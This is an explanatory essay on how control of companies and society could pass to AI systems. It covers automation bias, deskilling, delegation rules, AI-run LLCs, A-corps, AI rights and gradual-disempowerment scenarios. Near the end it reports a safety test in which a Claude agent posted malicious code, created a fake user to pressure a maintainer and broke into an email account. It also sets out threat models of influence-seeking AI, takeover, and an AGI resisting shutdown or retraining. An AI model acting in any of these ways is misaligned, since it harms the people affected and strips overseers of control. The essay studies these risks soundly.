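Even people who review a decision may miss its flaws because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments, but a larger share of those in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make the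 experts abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants dropped their own answer for incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9 per cent in one group and 9.0 per cent in the other.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) had 2,784 participants check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had taken from company reports. They were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra effort. If a purchasing system requires one click to approve an order but a written explanation to reject it, people will probably approve some orders they should reject. Amazon's requirement that managers justify each override may have had the same effect, intentionally or not.

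### Whether people forget how to do the work

A manager who only approves orders may gradually lose the ability to place them. The evidence is mixed, and the most relevant studies come from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

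A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI assistance. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 1,000 colonoscopies in each period, the trial could still have missed a real loss of a few percentage points.

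AI's effect on people learning a skill seems to depend largely on how they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved results at the time but worsened later work without it. The harm was mostly to people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In another experiment, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz. But students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) scored higher after studying with AI, and part of the gain remained a week later.

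*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, found a similar divide. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most of them, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests.

Handing over purchasing is more like asking for solutions than for hints. People in most of these studies also kept doing the task in some form, but Marlow's purchasing manager no longer does it at all in the last two stages. The studies may therefore understate what a company would lose over several years.

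### A company run by its own procedures

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *A brief history of the automated corporation: Looking back from 2041* imagines where many such handovers might lead. Cotton-Barratt describes it as one possible future and states that it is not a prediction.

In the story, office workers of the late 2020s consult AI every day, and managers reorganize work to make it easier to automate. By the mid-2030s, companies also consult AI on which tasks to automate next. Experts monitor the automated processes closely at first, but companies soon automate most of this monitoring too. The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Within a few years, though, many companies have a human board, some human staff and almost no human managers.

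These companies call on specialised AI systems briefly, for particular tasks, rather than relying on a custom-built mind to run them. None of the systems has to pursue a long-term plan, and control lies in how the tasks fit together. Deciding what to automate next is also a management task, so once companies leave it to AI, each handover makes the next one easier to arrange.

The story doesn't end in catastrophe. Its automated companies cause less of the harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run companies they replace, although some researchers still worry about events that could trigger mass errors. A fictional history can't show that any of this is likely, but the real company that He and colleagues studied, like those in the story, automated much of its checking soon after it automated the work.

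### Delegating with limits

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, examine how to delegate without losing track of who is responsible. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, they argue that delegation divides up a task and also transfers authority and responsibility, so the parties should agree in advance on roles, limits and monitoring.

How much freedom an AI should get depends partly on whether someone can undo its work. An agent can draft an email fairly freely, but sending it or making a financial trade calls for stricter control. Under a rule called "contract-first decomposition", the delegator assigns a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. If the result would be too vague or too difficult to check, the delegator splits the task into smaller ones until each is easy to verify.

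At Marlow, "buy taps well" would fail this test. The owner could instead ask the AI to get three quotes, confirm that the taps have a safety certificate and keep the order within 10 per cent of forecast sales, all of which someone can check. But an AI could do all three and still choose a supplier that goes bankrupt the next year. The rule suits routine purchasing better than a purchasing director's strategic choices.

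Tomašev and colleagues also worry that in long chains of delegation, a small misunderstanding can spread because each AI passes on any instruction that breaks no clear rule. They want agents to stop and question ambiguous requests, or ask a person. Each question uses some of the time the company hoped to save. They accept that careful monitoring can make AI more expensive than a person for high-stakes work.

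Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a way for authority to move back as well as forward. The company combines the AI's recommendation with one from an independently tested method:

action = *w* × AI's recommendation + (1 − *w*) × tested method's recommendation

If the AI proposes ordering 1,000 taps and Marlow's old stock formula gives 600, a weight *w* of 0.5 leads to an order of 800. The weight rises as evidence of the AI's reliability accumulates and falls when that evidence gets worse. The AI's statements of confidence are not enough to raise it. In Dixon's simulations, this policy did best in most conditions, but a simpler rule that returned quickly to the tested method did better when the AI was consistently poor.

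Averaging works for quantities but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to close a factory. The method also requires Marlow to keep its old formula up to date, and companies automate to avoid that kind of expense.

### Taking authority back

Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can later reverse the decision at a cost. A sensible boss reverses it only when the expected loss from letting it stand is larger than that cost. A manager who monitors a purchasing AI is in much the same position, and the cost of stepping in is likely to grow.

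Suppose returning purchasing to people would cost Marlow $30,000 in the first year, while the old buyer still works there. After five years it would cost $150,000. Marlow would have to hire and train a buyer, who would need to reconstruct the reasons for past orders from incomplete records. Suppliers that had connected their systems to the AI would have to deal with a person again, and deliveries would probably be late for months. If keeping the AI would lose Marlow $60,000 through poor purchases, the owner would save money by taking purchasing back in the first year but not after five years.

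Amazon's experience shows how the skills can disperse. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* reports that many of the managers who used to deal with suppliers have moved to other roles. It also describes how Amazon's software once failed to forecast demand for white socks. A review of the data found 58,000 colour categories, many created by odd spellings. People could still trace the problem and fix it, which would have been harder if nobody had known what inputs the system used.

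Owners can still replace software much more easily than staff. A program has no notice period or severance pay, and current AI systems seldom resist being replaced. The owner can test a replacement alongside the old system and often switch back if it does worse. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped the AI coding tool Cursor in February 2026, about seven months after the company's developers began using another tool, Claude Code. The company's output per developer was higher that April than ever before.

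This is a good reply to Sotala and Yampolskiy's claim that AGIs would become ever harder to replace, but only for individual systems. The company replaced one AI tool with another, and its developers did not go back to writing most of the code themselves. An owner who can stop using any one AI system at a week's notice may still be unable to run the company without AI.

When an AI system is easy to replace with another, a company also has less reason to keep people in practice. Suppose Marlow could pay someone $12,000 a year to place orders by hand one day a week, which would keep the cost of returning to human buyers at $30,000 instead of $150,000. That is worth the money only if the chance of having to return is above 10 per cent a year. An owner who could switch to another AI would probably put the chance lower and cancel the arrangement. In an emergency, Marlow could hire a buyer from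 another company, as long as other companies still employed some.

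## The law on AI-run companies and proposals to keep people in charge

The owner of Marlow Fittings needs nobody's permission to let an AI order stock, set prices and decide which builders get credit. Company law is mostly about who is responsible for a company's decisions, and much less about how that person makes them. An AI-run company that keeps its human owners and directors therefore raises few legal problems. Lawyers disagree more about whether a company could have no people at all.

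### A company with no people in it

An AI system can't own a bank account or sign a lease, because the law treats it as property. It can't formally act on someone's behalf either, since American law requires an agent to be a person, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. A company, however, is a legal person and can own things, make contracts and sue. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, worked out how software could use a company's legal powers with no person in charge.

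Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed using a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern set out the four-step method more fully in 2015, and a European journal published *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* in 2016.

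1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the AI's hardware and the rights to its software to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

Nobody inside the company can then overrule the AI. The state can still regulate or dissolve the company, and people can still sue it. The AI could be fairly simple, such as a program that buys and resells online storage. It would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could pay one in advance. Sotala cited this method of giving an AI control of a company in 2018 and suggested that a start-up might put several AI systems in charge of a company each, risking only the money it gave them.

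The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC carry on after step 4. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and Scherer argued that courts would reject a reading of the law that led to such an absurd result.

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) replied that several statutes already provide for LLCs without members. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but its operating agreement can change that period. Virginia sets no default limit. Even after dissolution, a company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

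Bayern also pointed out that a court would probably face the question only after the company had already done business. Suppose an AI-run LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours sue eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is hard to see what the court should do about the sale, or what wrong the neighbours have suffered.

Courts might still agree with Scherer, but founders have ways to avoid the question. A founder can form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both, which leaves each company with the member the law requires. A founder can also recruit 1,000 strangers as members and require 990 votes for any change. Bayern suggests paying 20 of them to promise always to vote no, though 11 would be enough to block any change.

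In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor LoPucki shares some of Scherer's doubts about LLCs with no members but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work. He extends the argument to corporations, partnerships and most types of company in most countries. Bayern argues that these companies would add little danger, because an AI can already do the same things if one willing person lends it a company. LoPucki answers that a human controller might refuse to do something cruel, and that the state can threaten a person with prison.

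LoPucki also worries that AI-run companies could copy themselves into other countries to escape a ban. If ten countries each had a 90 per cent chance of banning them, a company with a copy in every country would have, on average, one legal copy left. If the countries decided independently, the chance of at least one legal copy would be about 65 per cent.

### Directors who only sign

Ordinary corporations seem to have a stronger safeguard. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Section 155 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person.

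Delaware's rule may be easy to avoid, since section 141(a) allows a corporation's founding document to put someone other than a board in charge. LoPucki tested this by setting up BA 230 Corporation, which has an LLC as its manager instead of a board. Delaware issued the charter, but that doesn't establish that the arrangement is valid, and a court might still reject it.

A company can satisfy both rules more simply by hiring a director who does what the AI proposes. LoPucki describes an established business in "nominee" directors, whose contracts often commit them to follow someone else's instructions. Official records listed two of them as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. If they worked 2,000 hours a year, they had less than half an hour for each company.

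Requiring a human director gives courts someone to hold responsible and is also meant to ensure that a person uses judgment on the company's behalf. A director who signs whatever the AI proposes can still be held responsible, at least if the courts can find them. But that director has only formal authority, while the AI has the real authority.

Such a director would be breaking British law, which requires directors to exercise independent judgment. Proving this is difficult if the AI's proposals were usually sensible, because a director who read them carefully would have approved most of them too. Delaware's section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and outside experts. An AI is none of these people, so it is unclear how far the section protects a director who relied on its advice. That uncertainty gives directors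 a reason to check the advice, or at least to have a human consultant endorse it.

A few organisations have given AI a place on the board. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that a program called VITAL would vote on its investments, although the law did not recognise it as a director. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC made an AI system a non-voting board observer. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member.

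These appointments matter less than they seem to. The human directors can outvote one AI, and everyone can see which way it voted. An AI without a seat would probably have more influence if it wrote all the board's papers and chose the options in them.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Legislators in Missouri and Oklahoma have proposed bans too.

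A ban on AI personhood alone does not prevent Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person, as any other company would be, and the AI only determines what the LLC does.

Ohio's House Bill 469 addresses this gap. As introduced in September 2025, it would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The bill would probably apply to an Ohio company whose operating agreement put an AI in charge, but it is unclear whether it would apply to one whose human manager always accepted the AI's advice.

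The bill would also have little effect on companies registered elsewhere, because American courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal management. A founder in Ohio could therefore register in another state and still do business in Ohio. LoPucki argues that governments have little reason to prevent this because they compete to sell company registrations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s.

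LoPucki argues that to control such companies, governments would have to regulate the most capable AI directly, forbid AI from controlling companies, make all companies reveal who owns them, and trace money as it moves across borders. LoPucki doubts that they could do all this in time. Other proposals assume that AI will run companies and aim to limit the consequences.

### Requiring people to make certain decisions

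A government could require people to make certain decisions, such as refusing someone credit or closing a factory. This would interrupt step 3 of Sotala's argument, in which a company gives its AI as much freedom as the job requires. It would also weaken step 4, because a company that kept people in charge would not fall behind domestic rivals that had to do the same.

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The main objection to such rules is that a person can approve an AI's decisions without really considering them.

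In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on credit scores that the German company Schufa calculated and banks used to decide who got a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A similar test could apply to a manager who nearly always accepts an AI's recommendation. The test works best for decisions that a company makes in large numbers, because its records then show how often people disagreed with the score.

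International competition is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, the owner's approval added about ten days to Marlow's work on each new tap, so a foreign rival without the rule could bring out new taps about a quarter more often. Governments can test imported taps for lead, but they can't tell from a tap whether a person approved its design.

The rule is most likely to survive for rare and serious decisions such as mergers, where an extra week for people to think does relatively little harm. But a company makes so few of these decisions that a regulator would struggle to tell whether people had really weighed them or only signed off.

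### Making companies pay for the harm

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm caused by its AI even if nobody was careless. This also affects step 3, because it makes handing a decision to an unreliable AI more expensive. The government does not have to decide which decisions need a person, and victims do not have to work out what the AI was doing or what anyone intended.

Compulsory insurance would extend the pressure to start-ups too poor to pay, but only if insurers were willing to sell it. Some insurers now exclude AI from their policies.

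The main objection is that liability favours whoever causes less harm, person or machine. Strict liability would therefore delay the transfer of control to AI systems that cause more harm than people and speed up the transfer to those that cause less. The serious consequences of mistakes had the same effect with Marlow's gas valves.

Liability also covers only harm that a victim can trace to a particular company. Suppose 10,000 companies hand purchasing to AI, and ten years later few people still know how to do it. People have lost some control over the economy, but no single company has injured anyone who could sue.

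Competition between countries is less of a problem here. Courts often apply the law of the place where an injury happened, so a company can't escape liability just by registering elsewhere. But LoPucki notes that the law of the place where a company is registered can determine whether victims may collect from its owners. An AI-run company with no assets could leave victims with nothing unless it had to carry insurance to do business.

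### Registered companies for AI agents

Liability requires someone to identify the AI that caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents come to the user's door because one or more of the AIs connected to a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which were responsible.

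Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". AI systems would run it, but it would have human owners and would have to disclose their names. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

An A-corp would act through digital keys. The AI manager would hold a master key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs. One AI might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another might be allowed to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against a public register before dealing with the AI. Investigators could later trace any action back through the permissions to the A-corp and its owners. The technology already exists, since browsers use a similar system to check websites.

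Arbel and colleagues want governments eventually to require AI agents that deal with the public to register. They would also require businesses to check an agent's registration. A voluntary scheme would not help a pedestrian run over by an AI-driven car, because the pedestrian never chose to deal with that AI. It would also fail where both sides preferred to stay anonymous. Reid and colleagues give another reason for shared rules: when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation can control.

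Unlike Bayern's company without members, an A-corp always has an owner. It doesn't block step 3, and would make it easier to put an AI in charge. It is meant to keep AI-run companies governable, so that courts can still find the owners and seize the companies' assets if AI comes to run much of the economy, as in step 6.

The proposal also aims to influence the AIs directly. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and it would hold both through its A-corp. Fines would reduce these resources, so a capable AI would have a reason to obey the law and to give important permissions only to AIs that shared its goals. A-corps that chose these AIs badly would run out of money and disappear.

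That argument explains why A-corps might become more coherent, but not why they would serve their owners. An A-corp could survive by keeping its resources away from its owner as well as from thieves. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's goals may differ from the owner's and note that the owner could then withdraw the money and close the company. This works only if the owner notices the difference, and an owner who leaves everything to AI may not notice it.

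Critics could also object that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by making AI-run companies legal, convenient and rich. But Arbel and colleagues expect AI to become a large part of the economy anyway, and without A-corps the gains might go to the few companies that develop it. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or allow an A-corp to grow only after it had built a good record.

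The reply is more convincing about money than about control. A tax can return income to people who no longer make business decisions, but the other remedies require voters and legislators to stay independent of the companies they regulate, and step 6 gives reason to doubt that they will. LoPucki points out that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, so AI-run companies could help pay for the campaign against regulating them.

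Still, a register could survive competition between countries better than a ban on AI-controlled companies would, because a government would enforce it through the banks and businesses in its own market, wherever the AI's company was registered. If a large economy required A-corp credentials to open a bank account, foreign AI agents would have a strong reason to get them. Recognizing foreign registers would be the weak point, because AI-run companies would look for the country that checked owners least carefully.

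### Giving AIs rights of their own

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier and more radical proposal by Salib and Goldstein, argues that AGIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. These rights are meant to protect humans from violent conflict with AI.

The argument starts with an AGI whose goals differ from those of the company that owns it. The company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AGI will want to prevent that. The two are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to disable the other first even though both would do better in peace.

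Some invented numbers show how trade could change the choice.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs if peaceful trade is worth 5 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 8 each |
| Only one attacks | 4 to the attacker, 0 to the other | 4 to the attacker, 0 to the other |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, people and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Trade makes peace the better choice for each side if the other also keeps it. Contracts make trade possible because they let each side enforce the other's promises. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cure for a type of cancer. Salib and Goldstein argue that a simple promise not to switch AIs off would work less well, because people could not convince an AI that they would always keep it.

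But trade doesn't guarantee peace, since attacking is still the better choice for a side that expects an attack. If trade is worth *g* to each side, and *p* is the chance that the other side will keep the peace, then peace pays better when

(3 + *g*)*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > 1/*g*. When trade is worth 5, each side needs to think there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the other will be peaceful. If trade is worth only 1.25, the figure rises to 80 per cent. The case for rights therefore weakens if people have less and less to offer. Salib and Goldstein answer that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable to AIs for longer than many expect.

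This proposal addresses what might happen after companies hand over control, if AI systems with real power had aims that conflicted with people's. It would do nothing to stop the transfer and could increase it, because AIs would own wealth themselves, whereas A-corps would belong to people. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not remove every danger, but regard them as necessary for imposing duties on AIs, since a court can't fine an AI that owns nothing.

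Competition would probably work against AI rights, because a company that had to bargain with its AI would keep less of the profit than a foreign rival that owned one. Idaho and Utah have also closed the most direct route to such rights by banning AI personhood. Their bans do not cover Bayern's LLC, but they prevent either state from recognising an AI as a holder of rights.

### Agreements between countries

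A national rule is easier to keep if other countries adopt it too. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

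Such an agreement would address step 4 at the level of countries. If every large economy required human control, none would gain business by dropping the requirement. The main objection is that governments could sign it and then interpret it loosely or fail to enforce it.

The history of company ownership rules makes this a serious concern. The United States and 36 other members of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, agreed that authorities should be able to find out who really owns and controls a company. According to LoPucki, the political scientist Jason Sharman tested compliance by asking 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 17 were willing to do so without independent proof of identity.

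Congress did not pass a law requiring most small companies to report their owners until 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it. If countries have this much trouble finding out who owns a company, they will have more trouble finding out whether the owner makes its decisions.

The Manchester Compact would be more likely to survive competition if outsiders could check whether companies complied with it. Inspectors could ask a company to show how often its managers reject the AI's proposals, or to run its purchasing without AI for a week. A general promise of human control would be easier to agree on, but a company could meet it by appointing a nominee director.

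## From companies to society: how far control could shift

Even if AI systems ran nearly every company in a country, people could still control the country by owning the companies' shares, electing the government and spending the money. Step 6 of Sotala's argument, in which large parts of society end up under AI control, therefore requires a reason why ownership and voting would stop giving people control. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed explanation.

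### Why economies and states serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and governments usually provide what people want tolerably well. People bring this about partly on purpose, when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that no economy or state has ever been able to run without people.

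A company that needs workers has to pay them. The workers spend their pay on things they want, so companies make those things. In the United States, pay has been around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

States need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that depends on taxes needs most people to pay willingly. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order or join a coup.

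AI could weaken all of these needs at about the same time. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI both to do the work and to decide what work to do.

### From wages to tax revenue to laws

The effect could spread from companies to the government. Suppose automation makes a country's economy ten times as large while total wages stay the same, and the state taxes all income at 30 per cent.

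| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Profits and other income from capital | 40 | 940 |
| State revenue | 30 | 300 |
| Share of state revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 6% |

Nobody's pay has fallen, but the state depends much less on workers. If they all went on strike for half a year, the state would lose 30 per cent of its revenue in the first economy and 3 per cent in the second. The real difference would be larger, because a strike in the first economy would also stop production and wipe out much of the profit.

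The government's interests change too. In the first economy, a law that raises wages by 1 per cent brings in 0.18 units of tax, and a law that raises profits by 1 per cent brings in 0.12. In the second, raising wages by 1 per cent still brings in 0.18, but raising profits by 1 per cent brings in 2.82, nearly sixteen times as much. The companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying. If they win rules that let them automate more, their profits grow, the state depends on them more, and they have more to spend on further lobbying.

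The obvious remedy is to tax the companies and share the money. If the state in the second economy paid out 200 of its 300 units, people's income from after-tax wages and state payments would rise from 42 units to 242, but 83 per cent of it would come from the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution would shift the problem rather than solve it. People would already have lost their economic power over the state, and they would now also depend on it for most of their income.

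The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Argument and evidence

*Gradual Disempowerment* supports its argument with historical examples, but it doesn't test the loop or estimate how fast it would run. Labour's steady share of income shows that economies have needed workers, but it doesn't show what governments do when that need disappears.

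The nearest thing to evidence comes from "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need relatively little tax from their citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tended to accompany less democratic government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government no longer depends on its citizens for tax. But even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, so these cases may understate what AI could do.

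Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most of them no longer work, few could fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians are very careful not to upset them because they vote. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners benefit from institutions that workers and soldiers keep in place, and that the theory would be properly tested only when nearly everyone was in the pensioners' position, which has not happened in any country.

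The lobbying step has better support, since companies run by people already lobby. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign to influence governments and culture. The campaign long delayed regulation, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most cigarette advertising. So companies can influence regulation in their favour without permanently escaping political control.

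### Three earlier stories about losing control

*What failure looks like* (2019), by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways control could shift to AI. The first could happen even if no AI system wanted power. AI would make it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure, and those measures would gradually stop reflecting what people care about. A police force that has to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints, and companies that have to increase profits might manipulate their customers and regulators.

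In the second route, some AI systems seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until a war, cyberattack or other shock left people unable to recover if many of them failed at once. After that, the systems would have no reason to keep cooperating. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but did not claim to know how often.

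Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focused on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In Critch's story, software that assists managers turns out to be able to do their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another because they can agree deals faster. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

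Critch tells the story three times. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax theirs. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch calls the process "agent-agnostic" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front.

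Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a similar economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). In his example, a battery company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. An automated fund then buys it, and automated lorry companies become its customers. Each change is profitable, but the company ends up with no connection to anyone who wants a battery. Alexander did not expect this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone had built such an economy.

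### Whether competition is enough

| Scenario | What drives it | Do the AI systems need aims of their own? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Economies and states stop needing people | No |
| Christiano's first route | AI pursues targets that are easy to measure | No |
| Christiano's second route | Training produces systems that seek influence | Yes |
| Critch's production web | Competition to produce more, faster | Not in principle, though the story gives them some |
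| Alexander's ascended economy | Companies buy, sell and invest without people | Not at first |

The disagreement is about the objectives of the companies in Critch's story, which nobody fully understands and which are left over from how developers trained the early software. If the AI in each company were instead aligned, meaning that it reliably did what the shareholders wanted, the company could still be fully automated and trade just as fast, but it would spend its profits as the shareholders wished. It isn't obvious why that should end badly for the shareholders.

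An AI-run company can harm people who don't own it. Suppose it can earn $100 million by draining a river, which would cost the ten million people nearby $100 each, or $1 billion in total. If the company's 100,000 shareholders are among those people, together they would lose $10 million and gain $100 million, so an AI that served them faithfully would drain the river.

Companies run by people have the same incentive, and governments restrain them with laws, fines and permits. So competition alone is not quite enough to shift control from people to AI systems. Either the AI systems must have aims that conflict with their owners', or governments must have become unable or unwilling to restrain companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* tries to explain the second condition, so the link between tax revenue and political power is the most important one to test.

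The difference between having a task and having aims may also be less clear in practice than in the table. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a case that Christiano described in November 2026 from a British government safety test. While trying to complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, it created a fake user to pressure them and broke into an email account. The agent was only trying to finish its assignment, but an agent that wanted influence for its own sake would have caused people just as much trouble.

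### Christiano's warning of November 2026

In the same Toronto lectures, Christiano gave a much more urgent warning than the one from 2019. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. If development went on as fast as possible, the risk would be "something like a coin flip".

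In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano put the risk over the next year at nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He bases this largely on a chance of about one in three that, unless AI developers slow down, they will produce superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year.

This process differs from Sotala's gradual one because a system could become that capable inside a data centre before any company had put it in charge of anything. The timescales differ too. In the earlier illustration of market competition, AI-run companies took 11 to 25 years to go from 1 per cent of a market to half of it. If Christiano is right about the next three years, most companies will still have human managers when the danger arrives. The warning is therefore a reason to worry about AI in general, but it does little to support step 6. It also depends more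 than the 2019 essay's first route does on AI systems having aims of their own.

### Owners and voters with AI on their side

People who expect humans to stay in charge can point out that AI would also strengthen the owners and voters who are supposed to control companies and governments. A small shareholder can't read every contract a company signs, and few voters read the laws that their representatives pass. An aligned AI could read both for a few dollars and tell each person what affects them. Their formal authority might then give them more real authority than it does now, because they would no longer lack information. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that argue for people's interests among the measures worth developing.

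Christiano replies in *What failure looks like* that investors may eventually have advisers who persuade them that their money is having the effect they wanted. If people judge an adviser by how satisfied they feel, training will favour advisers that are good at making people feel satisfied. This reply assumes that the advisers are not aligned. Judging whether that assumption is reasonable depends on research into training AI, and most of the evidence about AI-run businesses has little bearing on it.

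Kulveit and colleagues also reply that even if every AI did what its user wanted, each user would still have competitors. A voter's AI might explain that a law would weaken human control, but the voter might reasonably still want the jobs or dividends it would bring, because a country that passed it would gain business from its neighbours. Better information would help people see this problem, but to solve it they would also need a way to make binding agreements with one another. Aligned AI might help them negotiate those agreements.

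Owning assets may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison applies best to people whose wealth is in old assets, such as houses. Someone who owned a small share of every company, including the new AI-run ones, would keep up with the economy. But many people own no shares and would have only their votes.

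### AI that polices AI

People might not have to supervise AI systems themselves if other AI systems could do it. Unlike police investigating criminals, an AI inspector can read everything a suspect system writes, test copies of it in staged situations and work at the same speed. An inspector may not need to be as capable as the system it watches, since finding a false invoice can be much easier than running a company.

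Christiano answered in 2019 that such defences work only while the defender understands more than the system it is trying to catch. If AI is more sophisticated than people, the defenders must also be AI systems, and the process that produced influence-seeking systems could make the defenders seek influence too. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy also rewards any system that is good at seeming trustworthy.

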